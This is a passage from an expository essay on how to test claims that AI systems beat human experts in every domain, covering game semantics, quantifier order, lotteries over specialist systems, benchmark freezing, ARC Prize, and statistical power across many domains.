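A generator for A can output −1, −2, −3 and so on, skipping any that the adversary has shown. Only finitely many of these are invalid, so the generator eventually stops making mistakes. A generator for B can do the same with positive integers.

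No generator works for the union, because the adversary can use the following strategy:

1. List −1, −2, −3 and so on until the generator outputs a new negative integer.
2. Jump past every positive integer that either player has used, skip one more, and list positive integers in order until the generator outputs a new positive one.
3. Return to the negative integers at the point where the list stopped, and repeat.

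If step 1 never ends, the language contains every negative integer but only finitely many positive ones, so it is in A. The generator keeps failing because it never outputs a new negative integer. If step 2 never ends, the language is in B, and the generator keeps failing because it never outputs a new positive integer. If the adversary switches between the steps forever, the language contains every negative integer and omits infinitely many positive ones, so it is in A. Each time step 2 ends, the generator has just output a positive integer that the adversary will never list, so the generator makes infinitely many mistakes.

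The union becomes easy if every language in A contains all the negative integers and every language in B contains all the positive ones. The generator can then compare the unbroken runs starting at −1 and 1, and output a new number from the side with the longer run. A missing number on one side stops that run permanently, while the other keeps growing. In the original example, both sides may have missing numbers, and no finite list shows which side is missing only finitely many.

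More computing power wouldn't help, since Hanneke and colleagues place no limit on the generator's computation. But the problem arises only when at least one of the two collections is uncountable. Computer programs can recognize only countably many languages, so in principle one generator can handle all of them, though it might need an enormous number of examples.

### When specialists combine

These theorems are about idealized learners with unlimited data. A learner that succeeds "in the limit" might need a trillion examples, and most of the results ignore computing time. The impossibility results also require infinitely many possible targets. If there are finitely many targets and each has a known program that always produces a value, one learner can identify them all by eliminating the programs whose outputs don't match the data.

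In real systems, specialists combine well when early evidence identifies the domain. The first sentence of a request is usually enough to distinguish contract law from organic synthesis. When the wording isn't enough, a small set of labeled examples may show which specialist performs better.

Domains that look the same until late are much harder for a single learner to handle. Suppose one negotiation system is best with honest partners, and another is best with partners who act honestly for years and then cheat on a large deal. The learner cannot tell from any record of honest deals which kind of partner it has.

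Balbach gives a mathematical version of this problem in finite learning, where a learner makes one guess and cannot change it. One class contains only the function that is always zero, and the other contains every function with a single 1 among the zeros. Each class has a learner, but their union doesn't, because a learner that guesses the zero function after a run of zeros will be wrong if a 1 appears later. A learner that can change its guess handles both classes, but it can't identify a function in the second class until the 1 appears, which in the negotiation would be after the partner had cheated. An evaluator should therefore test the selector on cases that look alike at the start, and count the losses that occur before it can tell them apart.

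## Who should move first in an evaluation?

Several of the impossibility proofs for learners work like a game in which an opponent waits for the learner's guess and then chooses the next case to make that guess wrong. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka used similar games from the 1960s on to explain what quantifiers mean, an approach called game semantics. This approach also helps to decide who should commit first when a developer claims that AI surpasses experts in every domain.

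### Truth as a winning strategy

Hintikka's game has two players, a verifier who defends a sentence and a falsifier who attacks it. They work through the sentence from left to right. The verifier picks an object at each "there is", and the falsifier picks one at each "for every". When no quantifiers remain, the sentence is a plain statement about the objects they picked, and the verifier wins if it is true.

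The original sentence is true if the verifier has a *winning strategy*, a way of choosing that wins every time, whatever the falsifier does. It is false if the falsifier has one. For "everyone has a mother", the falsifier picks a person and the verifier wins by picking that person's mother. For "there is a person who is the mother of everybody", the verifier has to pick first. The falsifier can then pick the same person and win, since nobody is her own mother.

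The players swap roles when a claim is negated. A critic who says the per-domain claim is false must therefore defend that denial by naming a domain in which every system fails.

In an AI evaluation, the developer is the verifier and the examiner is the falsifier. The table repeats the invented win rates of systems A, B and C against the best human experts, and adds the lowest score for each system and the highest score in each domain.

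| | Law | Chemistry | Negotiation | System's lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| System B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| System C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Domain's highest | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | |

Under the single-system definition, the developer first names a system, and the examiner then looks for a domain it fails. The examiner can answer A with chemistry, B with law, and C with either, so the claim that one system passes in every domain is false. Under the per-domain definition, the examiner names a domain first, and the developer then looks for a system that passes in it. The developer can answer law with A, chemistry with B, and negotiation with any of the three, so the claim that every domain has a system that passes is true.

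The player who moves second needs a reply to every possible first move. In the per-domain game, the developer's replies form a function f that assigns a system f(d) to each domain d. Logicians call this a Skolem function, after the Norwegian logician Thoralf Skolem. The per-domain claim is true exactly when some such function wins:

∃f ∀d Beats(f(d), d).

With three systems and three domains, there are 27 possible functions, and three of them win. All three assign A to law and B to chemistry, and differ only in which system they assign to negotiation. The selector in a bundle of specialists implements such a function.

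In the single-system game, the developer has to use the same system for every domain, so f must be constant. Only three of the 27 functions are constant, and none of them wins.

### Moving second without seeing the domain

Hintikka and the logician Gabriel Sandu later extended these games to players who can't see all of each other's moves. Their independence-friendly logic, which dates from 1989, uses a slash for a choice that a player makes without knowing an earlier one:

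∀d (∃s/∀d) Beats(s, d).

This means that for every domain there is a system, which the verifier picks without seeing the domain. A developer who doesn't know the domain can't match the system to it, so f must again be constant. The sentence is therefore true exactly when the single-system claim is true, even though "for every" comes first, as in the per-domain definition.

The developer therefore benefits from moving second only if it learns something about the examiner's choice of domain before submitting the system. If the examiner seals the name of a domain in an envelope on Monday and receives the system on Tuesday, the developer is no better off than if it had submitted the system before the examiner chose.

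The envelope does make a difference to the examiner. When both players can see every move, one of them always has a winning strategy. With the envelope, it's possible that neither does. Here, the developer has no system that wins in every domain, and the examiner has no domain that defeats all three systems. In independence-friendly logic, such a sentence is neither true nor false, whereas the ordinary single-system claim about A, B and C is false.

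A test domain sealed in advance can let a weak system pass. If that domain is negotiation, all three systems pass. An examiner who chooses after studying the finished system can pick its worst domain.

### What is the second move worth?

Now suppose the developer wants the highest win rate and the examiner wants the lowest. A developer who moves first should choose C, which never scores below 0.45, although it beats the experts in fewer domains than A or B. A developer who moves second can choose the best system for the examiner's domain, so the examiner should choose negotiation, where the best system scores 0.70. Seeing the domain first therefore raises the developer's win rate by 0.25.

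Choosing at random recovers part of that difference. Suppose a bundle draws a system for each contest, with a chance of 5/11 for A, 5/11 for B and 1/11 for C. The examiner knows these chances but can't see the draw before naming the domain. The bundle's win rates are:

- Law: (5 × 0.90 + 5 × 0.30 + 0.45) / 11 = 0.586
- Chemistry: (5 × 0.40 + 5 × 0.80 + 0.45) / 11 = 0.586
- Negotiation: (5 × 0.60 + 5 × 0.55 + 0.70) / 11 = 0.586

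No other lottery over these systems can guarantee more, because the examiner can use a lottery too. If the examiner picks law 15.5 percent of the time, chemistry 30 percent and negotiation 54.5 percent, each system wins 58.6 percent of its contests on average, and so does any mixture of them. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss and both can use lotteries, the highest average one player can guarantee equals the lowest average the other can hold it to. Committing to a lottery first is therefore no disadvantage, as long as the draw stays hidden. If the examiner could see each draw before choosing the domain, this bundle would win only about 36 percent of its contests.

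This is awkward for any definition that counts winning more than half of the contests as beating the experts. The bundle passes in all three domains without identifying any task's subject, although each of its systems fails in at least one domain. No person chooses the specialist, and the evaluator tests the bundle as a whole, so the bundle counts as one system under the practical rule for bundles and meets the single-system definition. Even choosing between A and B by coin toss would pass, winning 60 percent of contests in law and chemistry and 57.5 percent in negotiation.

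The bundle passes because the evaluator averages its results across contests before comparing the win rate with one half. But a client usually wants one adviser for a whole case. If the bundle draws once per client, 6 out of 11 law clients will get B or C, which lose to the best lawyer more often than they win. An evaluator could instead mark each possible draw as a pass or a fail in the domain, and then average. By that measure, no lottery can guarantee a pass more than half the time, and the coin toss between A and B reaches that limit.

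Raising the required win rate also exposes the blind draw:

| Win rate required in every domain | Simplest arrangement that achieves it |
|---|---|
| up to 0.45 | system C alone |
| above 0.45, up to about 0.586 | a lottery |
| above 0.586, up to 0.70 | a selector that recognizes the domain |
| above 0.70 | none |

A bundle's win rate is evidence that its selector can tell domains apart only if that rate is higher than the best lottery's. An evaluator can calculate the best lottery's win rate from the separate scores of the bundle's parts.

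### Freezing the system

A test of the single-system definition should follow the order of moves in its game:

1. The developer and the examiner agree on which domains are eligible, which experts to compare with and what resources each side may use.
2. The developer hands over the complete system, including the model, the harness and any selector, and can't change it afterward.
3. The examiner chooses the domains and prepares tasks that the developer hasn't seen.
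4. The system does the tasks where the developer can't intervene.

Under the per-domain definition, the examiner first announces the domain. The developer then has an agreed time to find or build a specialist system and freeze it. The examiner produces new tasks from that domain only after the freeze, because a program can print the answers to tasks that are already public.

When a test is already published, the developer moves last and can change the system to suit it. Good results on twenty published tests therefore don't establish a single-system claim, even if the same model took all of them, because the developer could have adapted the harness to each test, which can change the score a great deal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another on the same set of games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.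 A developer who reports the score from the better harness for each test has chosen the system after seeing the domain.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared a fixed harness on 25 public games with one whose memory the agent could revise and another whose memory, skills and tools it could revise. It found clear benefits from letting the harness change. A developer can freeze a system and still let it learn by freezing its starting state and the rules for changing it. The examiner should then restore that starting state before each domain, unless the claim is about a system that builds up skills across domains.

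It is less clear how much the examiner and the competing human experts should know about the frozen system. In Hintikka's game the falsifier sees everything the verifier has picked, so the examiner may study the system for weaknesses before choosing a domain. Giving the experts the same knowledge would change the contest. Ismail (2022) proves in *Political economy of superhuman AI* that a superhuman AI can't exist if a rational human opponent may read its code and the AI can't predict the human's choices.

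Ismail's definition follows the single-system order. The same AI must outperform a representative human in at least one two-player game, must not be outperformed in any, and must never use a strategy that experts judge to be below average. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to continue or stop while the total payoff grows. Each player would like to stop just before the other does. Two perfectly rational players, reasoning backward from the last turn, would stop at the first turn. But in experiments with long versions of the game, people mostly continue and earn more by doing so.

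An AI that stops at once therefore plays below average. If the AI is likely enough to continue, a human who has read its code can time the stop to come out ahead. Either way, the AI fails the definition. Ismail accepts that a human without access to the code has to guess the AI's strategy, and that the AI may then be superhuman. The theorem thus depends on the human knowing the AI's strategy before replying, and it doesn't limit what AI can do in an ordinary contest. An examiner can avoid the problem by using knowledge of the system to choose domains without sharing that knowledge with the experts who compete in them.

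### ARC Prize as a falsifier

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, plays the falsifier's role systematically. Its *ARC-AGI Series* states the tests' design principle as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". The first two ARC-AGI tests use puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions or stated goals.

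In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, developers must commit to their code without seeing the final games. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio* reports that these games run only on the foundation's servers, so developers must submit their code, which is tested on whether it can complete a game on the first attempt. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) adds that the code runs on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours, without network access. Developers also need some assurance that the examiner is fair, and ARC Prize has set up a panel of outside academics to audit its testing.

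The foundation wrote these games before it received the code, so they work like the sealed envelope. The seal is weaker for commercial models. Companies don't hand these over, so the foundation tests them on "semi-private" tasks that pass through the companies' servers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that these tasks could leak.

Chollet and colleagues also describe a problem that can arise even if no private task leaks. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers from an earlier ARC test and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. These match ARC's color code, but the foundation's instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colors. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material, though they can't tell whether that was deliberate or how much it helped. Even when the test tasks and their answers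 are hidden, developers can learn from public puzzles what kind of task to train for, and that practice can raise scores on the private ones.

The foundation responds by changing the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls the gap between AI and human-level intelligence "definitionally a moving target", which requires new tests as AI improves. Releasing a new format resembles a proper single-system test, because the existing models are already complete and the designers know where earlier ones failed. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the frontier score at release as 0.26 percent. Developers can then train new models for the format, which begins another round. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the next test, ARC-AGI-4, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027 and will require inventing new ideas.

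François Chollet, who created the tests, proposed in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise a task that is easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues repeated this criterion in January 2026 and said AI had not yet met it. In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize defined AGI as one system's ability to learn everything people can learn, with no more effort than they need. It added that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove AGI, because its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world.

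These two statements can have different quantifier orders. If "hard for AI" means hard for every AI system, running out of such tasks shows only that each easy task has some system that can do it, which is the per-domain order. One model might solve all the puzzles and another all the games. The September definition requires one system to acquire every skill, which is the single-system order for a learner.

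The claim that humans can solve 100 percent of ARC tasks follows the per-domain order, because it allows different people to solve different tasks, while a perfect AI score has to come from one system. Two people who tried the private tasks of the first ARC test scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved all of them. For the second test, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it.

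Chollet's criterion compares AI with ordinary people, so an AI that met it might still do worse than experts in law or chemistry. The tests are more useful for refuting the claim that a system surpasses experts everywhere, because one domain where it doesn't is enough. A system that does worse than untrained people across a whole class of tasks presumably does worse than experts at those tasks too.

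### Can one game settle the matter?

A system that passes an examiner's test has won one play of the game, which doesn't prove that it has a winning strategy. *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (Wissmann, 2026) analyzes a simple game that shows the difference. A teacher thinks of a whole number, and a learner guesses until it is right, hearing "too high" or "too low" after each wrong guess. A learner that counts up from 0 finds the number 0 in one guess, whereas Wissmann's version of binary search takes two. An examiner who happened to pick 0 would therefore prefer the learner that counts, even though it takes 1,001 guesses to find the number 1,000 and binary search takes at most 21.

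The hardest teacher for a learner leaves its number undecided at the start. It answers each guess so that about half of the remaining numbers stay possible, and accepts a guess as correct only when no other number is left. For a range of 1,000 numbers, any learner then needs at least ten guesses. Wissmann's computer-checked proof for binary search holds even against teachers like this, because it relies only on the answers being consistent with some number.

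Nobody has a comparable proof that an AI system will beat every lawyer or chemist, because nobody can specify all the tasks an examiner might choose. Chollet's criterion has the same problem. If designers stop finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, there may still be some they haven't thought of.

A single defeat can also mislead evaluators. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is broader. They argue that general intelligence is a matter of degree, and that any single scale for it would be arbitrary because there is no correct way to list and weigh all the possible goals. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that outperforms people at many tasks but makes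 errors at others that few people would make.

On this view, an image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do when an optical illusion fools them. Nobody concludes from optical illusions that people lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same standard to successes, and deny that an AI's high IQ test score shows broad ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument fits best with definitions that use the word "most", such as OpenAI's Charter and the Levels of AGI, which already allow a system some weak domains. The argument conflicts with ARC Prize's criterion. In an interview in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the foundation's representative said that there is no AGI as long as anyone can find problems that humans can do and AI can't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject that inference if the problems were few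 and odd. Near-total failure across a large set of varied games is harder to dismiss as one blind spot, but they would still object to using tasks that suit humans as the standard for general intelligence.

Even if the argument is right, a claim under either of the two strict definitions fails if the system loses to the experts in one domain, however intelligent the system is. But the argument does give a reason to question whether general intelligence should require surpassing experts in every domain. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems have different architectures. If they are right, an examiner could keep winning the single-system game against systems that outperform people almost everywhere.

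But one strange error does not show that a system has lost a domain. System A loses a tenth of its contests in law and still beats the best lawyer overall. An examiner who finds an odd failure can set more tasks of the same kind to see whether it is a rare slip or a consistent weakness. A consistent weakness in maritime insurance disputes, for example, refutes a claim about "every domain" only if maritime insurance counts as its own domain, which the two sides should have settled before the developer froze the system.

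## How much evidence does it take to establish or deny each definition?

Both definitions combine many claims of the form "this system beats the experts in this domain". Even one such claim takes a lot of evidence, as a well-documented case from an online strategy game shows.

### One domain

In Generals.io, players command armies on a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and try to capture each other's bases. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that learned the one-on-one game by playing against itself. One fixed version of the agent played on the game's public ranking ladder for two months and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5 percent).

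An agent could reach that total by beating weak players and losing to the best, so Straka and colleagues also split the results by opponent. The last column below gives a lower bound on the true win rate, calculated with a method that sets the bound too high at most 5 percent of the time.

| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% | 85% |
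| Humans rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% | 79% |
| Humans rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% | 75% |
| Humans rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% | 63% |
| Mithraaaa, a top-rated human | 189–67 | 73.8% | 68% |
| shimatetsu, a top-rated human | 32–18 | 64.0% | 51% |
| Human.exe, an earlier program | 13–0 | 100% | 79% |

Every lower bound is above 50 percent. The evidence is thinnest for shimatetsu, where one fewer win would have put the bound below half.

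The agent's 13–0 record against Human.exe supports a true win rate of at least about 79 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the true win rate is p, the chance of winning 13 games in a row is p¹³, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.79. In general, n wins without a loss support a win rate of at least 0.05^(1/n) at the same confidence level.

The agent might rarely have played the strongest human, so Straka and colleagues recalculated ratings for all 14,616 players from the 173,776 ranked games of those two months. They used six versions of two rating systems, and the agent came first every time. To see whether luck could explain its lead under Elo, the rating system used in chess, they drew days at random to make 20,000 artificial versions of the period. In each version they compared the agent with whichever rival had the highest rating, rather than always with the actual runner-up, to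 test whether it beats every player and not just that one.

A rival matched or overtook the agent in 0.3 percent of these versions when the ratings drew on a long history of games. The figure rose to 6 percent with a shorter history, and to 25 percent when the ratings reflected little more than each player's last ten games. The agent also led all ten weekly standings, but Straka and colleagues count these as one continuous record, not ten independent tests.

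This evidence strongly supports the word "superhuman". The system didn't change during the test, it played the best available humans often enough to measure its win rate against each, and anyone can replay the games. The claim is also narrow, since it doesn't cover the game's team and free-for-all modes.

Comparisons in paid professions can rest on much less evidence. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, compared AI models with 12 junior accountants on four simplified tasks for the company Mercor. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. The accountants averaged about 37 percent, and most of their attempts took half an hour to three hours. This is convincing evidence that the model beats junior accountants at those tasks, but no senior accountants took part.

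Four tasks are also a small sample of accounting work. By the rule for perfect records, 20 successes support a success rate of at least 86 percent on the tasks tested. If the four tasks were a random sample of accounting work, success at all four would support the claim that the model can do at least 47 percent of it.

### Passing in every domain

Suppose an evaluator tests one system in 40 domains, and each test has at most a 5 percent chance of passing a system that doesn't beat the experts in that domain. The evaluator accepts the single-system claim only if the system passes all 40 tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Roger Berger in 1982.

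Running many tests usually calls for a stricter standard on each, because every test is another chance for a lucky pass. An intersection-union test doesn't need this correction, because the system must pass in every domain. If the claim is false, the system doesn't beat the experts in at least one domain, and the evaluator can accept the claim only if the system gets a lucky pass there. The chance of that is at most 5 percent, however many domains are tested.

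Drug regulators use the same rule for treatments that must have several effects. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the example of a migraine drug that has to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) notes that such a test is conservative, meaning it usually makes fewer false claims than its limit allows. For example, a system that merely equals the experts in two unrelated domains has at most a 0.25 percent chance of passing in both.

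But a system that meets the single-system definition will often fail at least one test. A test's *power* is the chance that a system that beats the experts will pass it. If each of 40 independent tests has 95 percent power, such a system has a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent, chance of passing them all, and it would fail two on average.

More contests in each domain would increase the statistical power. The table is based on a hypothetical system that beats the best expert 60 percent of the time in every domain, and the contest numbers are approximate.

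| Domains | Chance of passing all, at 95% power each | Contests per domain for a 95% chance of passing all | Total contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 275 | 275 |
| 10 | 60% | 440 | 4,400 |
| 40 | 13% | 540 | 21,600 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 600 | 60,000 |

A large lead over the experts is much cheaper to prove than a small one. Jaffe and Sherburn reported a cost of $9,123 per human attempt in machine-learning research. At that rate, 21,600 contests would cost about $197 million. A system that won 80 percent of its contests would need only about 50 per domain, for a total of about $18 million.

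The FDA rejects making each test easier to compensate for the lost power, even by raising the error allowed on each test from 5 to 6 or 7 percent. With easier tests, a drug that clearly relieved headaches but did nothing for the other symptom would be more likely to pass, and so would an AI system with a single weak domain. The FDA also advises caution about requiring more than two effects at once, because of the loss of power, and a test of the single-system definition might require 40.

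The 13 percent figure depends on the tests being independent. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* discusses how correlation between two required effects changes the chance of showing both. In a drug trial, the same patients provide both measurements, so a lucky sample can improve both results. AI tests in law and chemistry use different tasks and experts, so luck in one is probably mostly unrelated to luck in the other. A shared fault, such as a harness that crashes on long documents, could still affect many domains.

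The per-domain definition loses power in the same way because it also covers every domain. Allowing a different system in each domain creates a new danger.

### Picking the best of many systems

Suppose 20 systems compete in one domain, and each is only as good as the expert, winning half its contests on average. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If each system has 100 contests, the luckiest will win about 59 on average, which is just enough to pass a test at the 5 percent level.

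A union-intersection test accepts a claim when at least one of several results is positive. Its name is easy to confuse with that of Berger's method. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger corrected commenters who had credited him with the union-intersection test.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) explains, for companies testing changes to their products, that "at least one" requires a stricter standard for each test, whereas "all or none" does not. The simplest correction for "at least one" divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 20 systems, each would have to pass at 0.25 percent instead of 5 percent.

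The per-domain claim puts one kind of test inside the other. Each domain needs only one passing system, so the evaluator must correct for the number of systems tested in it. Requiring a passing system in every domain needs no further correction. Suppose specialists easily beat the experts in 39 domains, but in the last one 20 systems only equal them. Without correcting for the number of systems, the evaluator would accept the false per-domain claim about 64 percent of the time.

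A developer who tests 20 general systems and reports whichever one passes in every domain has the same problem. The tests are most likely to support a false single-system claim if each of the 20 falls just short in one domain and does well in the others.

The evaluator can avoid the correction by retesting only the winning system on new tasks. The developer can then use the first set of tasks to choose that system in any way. If the system merely equals the expert, its earlier luck doesn't help, and its chance of passing is back to 5 percent. The experts should do the new tasks too, because if they happened to do badly the first time, reusing their results would preserve part of the system's luck.

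*JobBench* (2026) shows how far a pooled result can differ from a single system's. It tests AI agents on 130 tasks from 35 occupations and grades each task against detailed criteria. The best of 36 models scored 45.9 percent, but across sampled runs from different agents, 95.4 percent of the criteria were met at least once. *JobBench* uses the second number only to show that the criteria are achievable. That number would be poor evidence for a per-domain claim, because luck can inflate a pooled score, just as it inflates a router's oracle score.

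A system can fairly choose among several answers if it does so before anyone grades them. OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did this on GDPval, a test in which professionals compare AI work with human work without being told which is which. They had GPT-5 produce four answers and another copy of the model pick one to submit, so the choice was part of the harness. If they had shown all four answers to the human graders and counted only the best grade, they would have been selecting for luck.

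### Domains that nobody tested

So far the list of domains has been short enough to test in full. For a longer list, an evaluator can test a random sample. If a system beats the experts in only 95 percent of domains, its chance of winning in all 59 randomly chosen domains is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. Winning in all 59 therefore supports the claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the system beats the experts in at least 95 percent of domains.

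| Claim | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| more than half of domains | 5 |
| at least 90% | 29 |
| at least 95% | 59 |
| at least 99% | 299 |

The evaluator can allow for failures by sampling more domains. Supporting "at least 95 percent" takes 59 domains if the system succeeds in all of them, and 93 if it fails in one. For "most domains", 59 successes in 100 are enough, because a system that succeeds in only half of all domains would do that well about 4 percent of the time.

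A sample can establish success in "every domain" only if it includes nearly all of them. If a list has 1,016 domains and the system fails in just one, the evaluator would have to test 966 to have a 95 percent chance of finding that failure. Success in 59 tested domains is compatible with about 50 failures elsewhere on the list. Sampling therefore cannot establish either strict definition, though it can establish definitions that require success in only "most" domains.

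The calculation also assumes that the test in each domain gives the right answer. If each test has 95 percent power, a system that beats the experts in every domain has only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 59. Lucky passes matter much less, because a 5 percent chance of one in each domain lowers the supported share to only slightly below 95 percent. An evaluator with money to spare should spend it on more contests per domain, or plan for a few failures.

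Random sampling requires a list of tasks to draw from, and AI researchers rarely have one. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks and calls for a diverse, representative sample, but someone must first choose the distribution. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) makes that choice explicit by sampling from a fixed set of tasks and measuring the share of task families in which a system reaches a threshold. The result applies to that set, which people still have to compile.

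Occupations are the closest thing to a ready-made list of domains. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 tests of AI agents with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database. The tests concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6 percent of US employment. Management accounts for only 1.4 percent of the test examples and legal work for 0.3 percent, although most of the work in both is digital. They suspect that researchers favor domains where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to check. If so, the tests may overstate how well AI does in other domains.

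GDPval had the widest coverage of the 43, but its 44 occupations aren't a random sample either. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine largest sectors of the US economy and chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in each. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes additional tasks that bring the total to 80 occupations, and states that the additions aren't a sample weighted by economic value.

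In *ORQA*, Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026) cover 116 occupations from 21 major groups. They based each group's share of the questions on its share of national wages, then chose occupations in descending order of total pay. An occupation also needed suitable documents from regulators, licensing bodies or similar sources, so jobs that people learn mainly by practice were probably less likely to be included. The questions test knowledge instead of the ability to do the job, and the results include no human scores.

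Some evaluators reject lists of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that AI revenue will be concentrated in a few sectors, so they chose 11 valuable domains and left out government, real estate and insurance. That choice makes sense for tracking commercial progress, but success in those domains can't support a claim about other domains. A system can also rank first overall without doing well in all 11. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering.

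An evaluator could draw 59 occupations at random from O\*NET and recruit leading experts in each, whether actuaries or sheet metal workers. Many occupations involve physical work, so the evaluator would have to give the AI a robot or restrict the claim to work done on a computer. Even a perfect result would apply only to paid occupations on a US list. The AI could also get a perfect result despite being weak in some domains within an occupation, such as tax law within the work of lawyers.

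### What a denial has to show

Denying a claim reverses its quantifiers, so the two definitions need different evidence against them.

| Denial | In symbols | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| System s doesn't beat the experts everywhere | ∃d not Beats(s, d) | one domain where s fails |
| No system meets the single-system definition | ∀s ∃d not Beats(s, d) | one failure for every system, possibly in different domains |
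| The per-domain definition is false | ∃d ∀s not Beats(s, d) | one domain where every system fails |

A poor result in one domain doesn't always count as a failure. The FDA warns that a trial may fail to demonstrate an effect because it had too few patients. A system that wins 45 of 100 contests against an expert hasn't shown that it's better, but a system exactly as good as the expert would do that badly 18 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, 59 or more wins show that the system is better than the expert, 41 or fewer show that it's worse, and anything in between is inconclusive.

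Critics can also pick out a result that is due to chance. If a system is only just better than the experts in all 40 domains, a critic who tests each domain at the 5 percent level has about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one where the system wrongly appears worse. The remedy is again to repeat the test in that domain with new tasks.

The ORQA results show how easily this could happen. GPT-5.4 answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly overall, but none of the questions for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. There were only about four questions per occupation. If every occupation had exactly four, and the model had a 60 percent chance of answering each correctly, it would get all four wrong in about three of the 116 occupations by chance. The zeros may reflect real gaps in its knowledge, but Krishnan and colleagues would need more questions for those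 occupations to show that. They would also need human scores to show that the model does worse than the experts.

To deny the single-system definition, a critic must also show that each unreleased system fails in at least one domain. Tests of public systems can't establish this, because those systems aren't a random sample and the unreleased ones may be the strongest. Finding one domain in which every system fails would be enough, but that is a demanding standard, since it would also refute the per-domain definition.

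For some kinds of system, a proof can replace the search for failures. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider systems that check whether a computer program always stops. They call a system "accurate" if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer, and "trusted" if people assume that it is accurate. For every accurate, trusted system A, they construct a program that people can prove will stop but A can't confirm. The simplest version assumes that A always responds:

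1. The program asks A whether the program itself will stop.
2. If A answers that it will, the program runs forever.
3. If A gives any other response, the program stops at once.

Answering "it will stop" would make A wrong, so an accurate system can't give that answer. The program therefore stops, and anybody who trusts A can work this out.

The theorem shows that for every system there is a task it can't solve, which is to judge whether a particular program will stop. That program differs from system to system. Another system could solve A's task and remain accurate by printing "it will stop" for A's program and declining to answer about any other. The theorem thus rules out a single accurate, trusted system that matches people on every task, but it allows each task to have some system that solves it.

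The theorem has little bearing on current language models, which make mistakes and so aren't accurate in this sense. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers, but one such failure wouldn't mean that a system fails across the whole domain of program checking.

Anyone who denies that the per-domain definition has been met must also rule out unreleased systems and, if the definition counts them, systems that developers could build within some budget. An open competition with a large prize would provide some evidence for the denial if nobody won, since a developer with a winning system would have a reason to enter. The denial also needs a date, because AI models can improve quickly. According to Barton, the best models scored below the average junior accountant on the Mercor tasks about 18 months before they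 scored at or near 100 percent.

### "The system can" and "there is a harness with which it can"

If the frozen system includes its harness, a failure refutes the claim about that combination. But people often make claims about the model alone, such as "this model can do a tax lawyer's job". A model can't do anything without a harness, so this claim means that there is some harness with which the model does the job. Showing that the model succeeds with one harness establishes the claim, but refuting it requires showing that the model fails with every harness.

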